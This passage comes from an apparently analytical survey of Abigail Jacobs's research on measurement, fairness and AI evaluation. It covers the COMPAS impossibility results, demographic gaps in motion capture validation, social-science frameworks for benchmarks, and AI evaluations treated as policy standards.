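Jacobs and Wallach claim that their framework could have helped developers anticipate harms like this one. This is plausible here, because anyone who wrote down "cost equals need" might have asked who gets less care than they need. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem without the framework, and the paper's other main cases were also known failures already. "Measurement and Fairness" makes a good case that mismatches can cause serious harm, but it can't show what share of algorithmic harms they cause or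 how often the framework would catch one in advance.

### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach's second claim is that fairness is an *essentially contested* construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. They argue that researchers' apparent disagreements about formulas for fairness are often disagreements about values.

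The main example in "Measurement and Fairness" is the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labeled white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants. It therefore lacked *error-rate balance*, which requires each kind of error to be equally common in both groups. Northpointe replied that COMPAS had *predictive parity*, meaning that among defendants labeled high risk, the same share of each group went on to reoffend.

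Both sides could be right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities in the dispute obey

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of those labeled high risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk and FNR is the share of reoffenders labeled low risk. In the data from Broward County, Florida, $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in both groups (invented numbers). The formula then gives an FPR of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. With unequal values of $p$, no imperfect tool can make all three of the other quantities equal.

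Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions. A given score must correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group, and the average score must be equal across groups both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

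These theorems partly support the claim about values. They prove that a choice is necessary but don't determine which one to make. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". But the dispute is partly about facts, because a person who valued both error-rate balance and predictive parity would face no conflict if the groups reoffended at the same rate.

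Those facts also depend on measurement, because the figures of 51% and 39% count only recorded recidivism. Chouldechova noted that US police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest statistics. If the two groups differ in how likely they are to get caught, the real gap in reoffending could be larger or smaller than the recorded one. The paper's first claim therefore complicates its second, because a debate about values can rest on a bad proxy.

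The conflict can also be milder in practice than in theory. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to satisfying incompatible criteria once researchers accepted small disparities. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), a system can satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity if people change their behavior in response to it. To do so, the system must attach different rewards or penalties to the same classification for different groups, and someone still has to decide whether that is fair.

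Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. People disagree about what makes two job applicants similar, so switching from groups to individuals doesn't end the argument over fairness. Jacobs and Wallach worry most that when experts present a choice between values as a choice between equations, the people the system will affect can't easily take part in the argument.

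Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which meaning of fairness they are measuring. They consider it impractical to require a single agreed meaning before measurement begins, as some traditions in the social sciences do. Stating the meaning makes two measures comparable, though it doesn't stop a company from choosing the meaning that its product satisfies most easily. They also warn that a "fair" label could lead people to adopt a system without examining it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) supports that warning with a proof that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair.

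### How later work uses the paper

Researchers now cite the paper well beyond fairness, especially in work on evaluating language models. The citations are mostly accurate but often make it sound more empirical than it is. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, wrote that Jacobs and Wallach "demonstrated" that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. Jacobs and Wallach argued that this can happen and gave examples, but they never measured how often. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) is more accurate when it says they "show" that choosing which outcome to predict involves contested values, although "show" is still a little strong. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites them among scholars who say that computer scientists mostly fail to define and validate their concepts. That is a fair account of their opinion, but they offered no survey to support it.

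In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) used all seven aspects to question the practice of having language models grade other models' writing. Their summary of the aspects is accurate except that it describes discriminant validity as a sign that a measure captures other constructs, when it is a sign that the measure does not. The error comes from "Measurement and Fairness", where the opening definition has the same problem but the next sentence corrects it.

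*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach with bringing the vocabulary of validity into machine learning, but says that evaluators still lacked a practical test. It proposes one for automated graders: a grader's verdict should change when an edit alters the relevant quality and stay the same when it doesn't. Researchers can compute the result, but they still have to decide which edits matter.

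Jacobs and Wallach have since helped to test two of the aspects on a large scale, as co-authors of *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with scoring rules. Testing convergent validity normally means comparing a measure with one that has already been validated, but few if any benchmarks have been, so the team compared whole groups of benchmarks that are supposed to measure similar things. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. This could mean either that some of the benchmarks are poor measures or that the concept has several parts.

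BBQ is a widely used test of social bias, but models' rankings on its accuracy score correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

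## Work at Michigan on AI evaluation and policy

Jacobs and her collaborators found that motion capture engineers still rely on measurements from the 1950s. By contrast, a test like BBQ is only a few years old, and researchers can still replace it.

### Bodies in motion capture

Motion capture systems use sensors, often cameras that track markers stuck to the skin, to infer how a body is moving. Film studios use them to animate characters, and clinics use them to study how patients walk. Some systems also estimate the forces on a joint, which requires the mass and center of gravity of each part of the body. Nobody can weigh a living person's lower leg separately, so the software uses a formula to estimate its mass from measurements such as height and weight. Any error in that estimate carries over to the force. For example, accelerating a 4 kg lower leg at 5 m/s² takes a net force of 20 newtons,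 but if the formula estimates the mass at 3.5 kg, the software calculates 17.5 newtons.

*The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2024) investigated where such formulas came from. Jacobs led the project with Emanuel Moss of Intel and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia. The team searched eight academic databases for papers on error and validation in body measurement and motion capture, followed citations back to earlier work, and analyzed 278 papers dating from the 1930s onward. One researcher read each paper in full and recorded which errors it addressed, how it measured them and who the subjects were. The team focused on errors to learn what worried researchers and what they took for granted, based on which errors they tried to reduce and which they ignored.

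One of the most influential sources was a 1955 study for the US Air Force by W. T. Dempster, who wanted to improve cockpit design. He dismembered the bodies of eight older white men and measured the parts. A similar study in 1975 used six male cadavers. Later researchers proposed simpler formulas, which assumed that each body part was rigid and equally dense throughout. They defended these formulas by showing that they agreed with Dempster's data.

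The subjects did not become much more varied when companies began selling motion capture systems. In the 1990s, several teams measured the error caused by markers shifting as skin and fat slide over bone. They described only two of their 37 subjects as overweight, and of the 33 whose sex they reported, 26 were male.

Since 2000, 97% of the validation studies in the review have compared a new system with an older one, and 62% have called the older system a "gold standard". A system that agrees well enough with a gold standard can then become one, without anyone having to check whether the first system was right. In 2005, researchers found that GAITRite, a walkway with pressure sensors, agreed strongly but not perfectly with a marker-based system. Twelve years later, another team called GAITRite a gold standard and used it to validate instrumented insoles.

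Only 12% of the studies compared accuracy across different kinds of people, and most of those compared healthy people with patients. Four looked at sex, three at age and two at body type and weight. One team that wanted to support stroke rehabilitation in Ethiopia tested its device in San Francisco. The team reported that 30 of its 31 subjects were right-handed but didn't report their race.

These figures show that evidence is missing, not that the systems fail. The review's best evidence of actual error is a study by Durkin and Dowling, who deliberately recruited people of different ages, sexes and builds. They found differences between groups that most of the formulas ignore. Harvey and colleagues present injuries and misdiagnoses as risks, not documented cases. They also acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant work and that none of them is primarily a motion capture researcher.

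The sequel, *Making Bodies* (Sloane, Jacobs and Moss, 2025), explains how old assumptions can carry over to systems that use no markers. Developers often use a data set called Human3.6M to train and test software that finds people's poses in ordinary images. The data set's creators recorded actors with Vicon's marker-based equipment and used the company's proprietary procedure to fit a skeleton to each body. A program that does well on Human3.6M may therefore be accurate only for people who resemble those actors.

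SURREAL, a data set of synthetic images, has several such layers. Its creators took body shapes from a 2002 survey that sampled three countries to represent all of NATO: the United States for its size and diversity, the Netherlands for its tall population, and Italy for its short one. They took poses from a database with no readily available demographic information. These choices may be good enough for a video game, but a hospital that uses software trained on SURREAL also depends on them.

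The link between these data sets and the cadavers is weaker than the paper suggests. Sloane, Jacobs and Moss write that Vicon's skeleton procedure puts the old assumptions into practice, but the procedure is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily inspect it, and software can locate a knee without data on the leg's weight. Their point about testing every new system on the same few bodies doesn't depend on that link.

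They propose a worksheet with seven headings, from the system's goal to the data, the validation and the assumptions. For example, a developer who has to write down that joint angles stand in for fatigue may notice that this needs evidence. The paper does not test the worksheet, and its authors say they left out the important step of involving the people the technology affects. They made the case for more representative systems to a wider audience in a magazine article, *The Measured Body* (Sloane, Jacobs and Moss, 2025).

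### From a concept to a score

People who evaluate generative AI often want to measure something with no physical counterpart, such as reasoning or stereotyping, whereas motion capture researchers can compare their estimates with a physical body. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai, et al., 2025), a position paper that came out of Jacobs's Microsoft fellowship, argues that social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. Jacobs is the last author. The team adapted a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier and applied it to text that demeans social groups.

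| Level | What it is | Demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the term | All social groups, and every idea of what demeans them |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Text that likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the numbers | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts |
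| Measurements | The numbers themselves | A reply with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3 |

Separating the levels helps mainly by letting different people contribute to each. A disability advocate may have nothing to say about annotation software, but can object that the definition leaves out a common way of demeaning disabled people, by calling them "inspirational". The advocate would have little to respond to if the definition existed only inside the software. An engineer can look for a bug that drops one of the counts from the total.

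The instrument matters even when everyone agrees on the definition. In a shorter version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), the instrument is a classifier that marks each reply as demeaning or not. Suppose two chatbots each write 100 replies. The first writes one reply with five demeaning comparisons, and the second writes three replies with one comparison each. By the classifier's count, the second chatbot is worse, with three demeaning replies to the first's one, but if the evaluator counts comparisons instead, the first is worse, by five to three.

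The evaluator must also choose which replies to measure. A hypothetical chatbot might demean someone in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations but in one of every ten when users try to provoke it. The ordinary rate is more useful for estimating what a typical user will see, and the provoked rate for finding weaknesses to fix. Ordinary use is especially hard to measure before release. What users type depends on the system's previous replies, so conversations with an older chatbot may be a poor guide.

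Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped create them had to rely on their own ideas and could disagree about whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Even if every crowdworker was careful, two systems' scores on such a test are hard to interpret.

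The team applied the same criticism to tests of mathematical reasoning. The MATH benchmark's creators describe it as a test of problem-solving, while FrontierMath's creators are interested in what AI could contribute to mathematical research. Earlier researchers had found that some models' arithmetic scores depended on how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. This dependence makes a score harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that a model can't reason.

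They also answered objections they had heard in conversation. One was that current tests are flawed but "kind of work", which they said is no longer good enough now that so many people use the systems. Their answer to people with no time for social scientists was that anyone can use the framework alone, though consulting others is wise when the stakes are high. The paper does not show that evaluations designed this way are better, and its main example has no results. A team with a deadline would reasonably want to know how much the extra work improves the measurements.

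### What benchmarks can do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review by other researchers, gives a better idea of how common these problems are. It started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one. For each benchmark, the experts answered a fixed set of questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it.

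About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, more than the position paper might suggest. But the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, and a definition can still be too vague to determine what belongs in the test. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Reuse can introduce limits unrelated to the new benchmark's purpose. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those questions may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

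Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 79, the difference could easily be due to chance. This omission is much easier to fix than a contested definition.

The review has its own measurement problems. Two people independently reviewed only 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also covers only published papers, not the private tests that AI companies run. A benchmark could also be valid even if its makers gave no evidence of it.

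Jacobs made a similar demand of AI developers in May 2025, in an MIT Technology Review article on building better benchmarks. Her university repeated the comments in *Jacobs: We need more effective methods to measure AI's true capabilities* (Hindi, 2025). She said that taking validity seriously means asking people to "show that their system does what they say it does." She thought that if they backed away from this, it would point to "a weakness in the AI world". The university gave the example of SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI tools can fix bugs in Python programs. Some developers train models to do well on it, so a higher score may not mean that a model is better at other programming work.

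Moritz Hardt, who was on the 2018 Berkeley panel with Jacobs, is more positive about what benchmarks have achieved. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls competition for the top of the leaderboard the main way machine learning advances. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have "in some sense, worked." But he agrees that benchmarks had little theory behind them, and that researchers put test data on the internet even though statisticians advised them to keep it locked away.

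Hardt and Jacobs are partly talking about different uses of a score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* compares the benchmark defenders have in mind to a compass and the one critics have in mind to a certificate. Suppose two models score 90 and 80 on one test but 75 and 65 on a fresh set of similar questions. The first test overstated how good both models were, but developers could still use it to tell which was better. A hospital deciding whether either model is safe to use needs more than the ranking.

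Hardt's argument is strong for the use he describes, because researchers can improve products with tests whose scores they don't fully understand. It is weaker for safety, where Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same concept often disagree about which model is better.

### Evaluations in place of standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Jacobs and her student Amina Abdu argue that companies and officials treat AI evaluations as if they were formal standards, like those for medical devices or food safety. Using NIST's definition, they emphasize that a standard is technical, that it rests on consensus, and that this consensus depends on experts in the relevant field and often on a recognized standards body.

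Evaluations have the first feature, because they produce numbers from a fixed procedure. Abdu and Jacobs argue that they mostly lack the other two. In other industries, people usually agree on a standard, then use an evaluation to check whether a product meets it. In AI, a company or research group can release a test without consulting anyone, and policymakers may then treat the test as the standard. A company can also choose the tests that suit it, because there are so many and so little agreement about which to use.

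They think evaluations get authority from standards because people assume that an evaluation is neutral, that experts in the subject designed it, and that it works equally well for everyone. The second assumption matters most to their argument, because it makes a company that writes a test of child safety or election misinformation look like an authority on those subjects. Their examples include OpenAI's public statements about safety and the US government's decision in June 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work centers on evaluations.

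Another example supports Abdu and Jacobs less well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was far less developed than the science of testing cars and airplanes, and asked for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei says the funding is meant to make a testing and auditing regime effective, and his low opinion of current tests is close to theirs. The essay relies on selected statements like this one, so it can't show how often policymakers confuse evaluations with standards.

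Abdu and Jacobs also point out problems with standards. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting procedures and rules for balanced representation, but since the 1980s small groups of companies have often written standards faster by leaving other interests out. Large companies have also promoted complicated standards that smaller competitors struggle to meet. Making AI evaluations more like standards could therefore give them more authority without making them fairer.

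The essay mainly recommends that policymakers establish meaningful standards before designing evaluations to check them. Experts in the relevant harm, such as privacy violations or discrimination, should help decide what a test measures, along with people affected by the systems. Policymakers should also create procedures that represent the public interest when groups negotiate standards and evaluations. The essay doesn't say who would pay for this or how a slow process could keep up with new models. AI companies could argue that writing their own tests is faster, as writing standards was for the small groups of the 1980s.

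In 2022 Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan wrote about the "hidden governance" of AI, meaning the policy decisions inside apparently technical choices. Jacobs returned to the subject in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2026. The idea follows from her earlier work on fairness. If a health system's choice of proxy determines who gets extra care, whoever chooses the proxy is making a policy decision.

Gasser and co-authors argued in 2026 that better instruments alone will not fix oversight. This is a fair caution against relying only on the four-level framework, and Jacobs and her co-authors largely agree with it. Wallach and colleagues wrote that understanding a problem better doesn't automatically lead to better policy, and Abdu and Jacobs put more weight on who has the authority to evaluate AI than on the quality of the tests. Any remaining disagreement is about how much oversight can gain from better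 measurement.

Jacobs says little in these works about how dangerous AI might become. In a footnote, she and Abdu refer to "speculative, fantastic theories of catastrophic risk and human extinction", and in another they say that choosing which risks to human life count as AI safety is a political project. They don't argue against these theories, and their recommendations don't depend on dismissing them. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has at least as much reason as they do to want tests of dangerous abilities to measure what they are supposed to.
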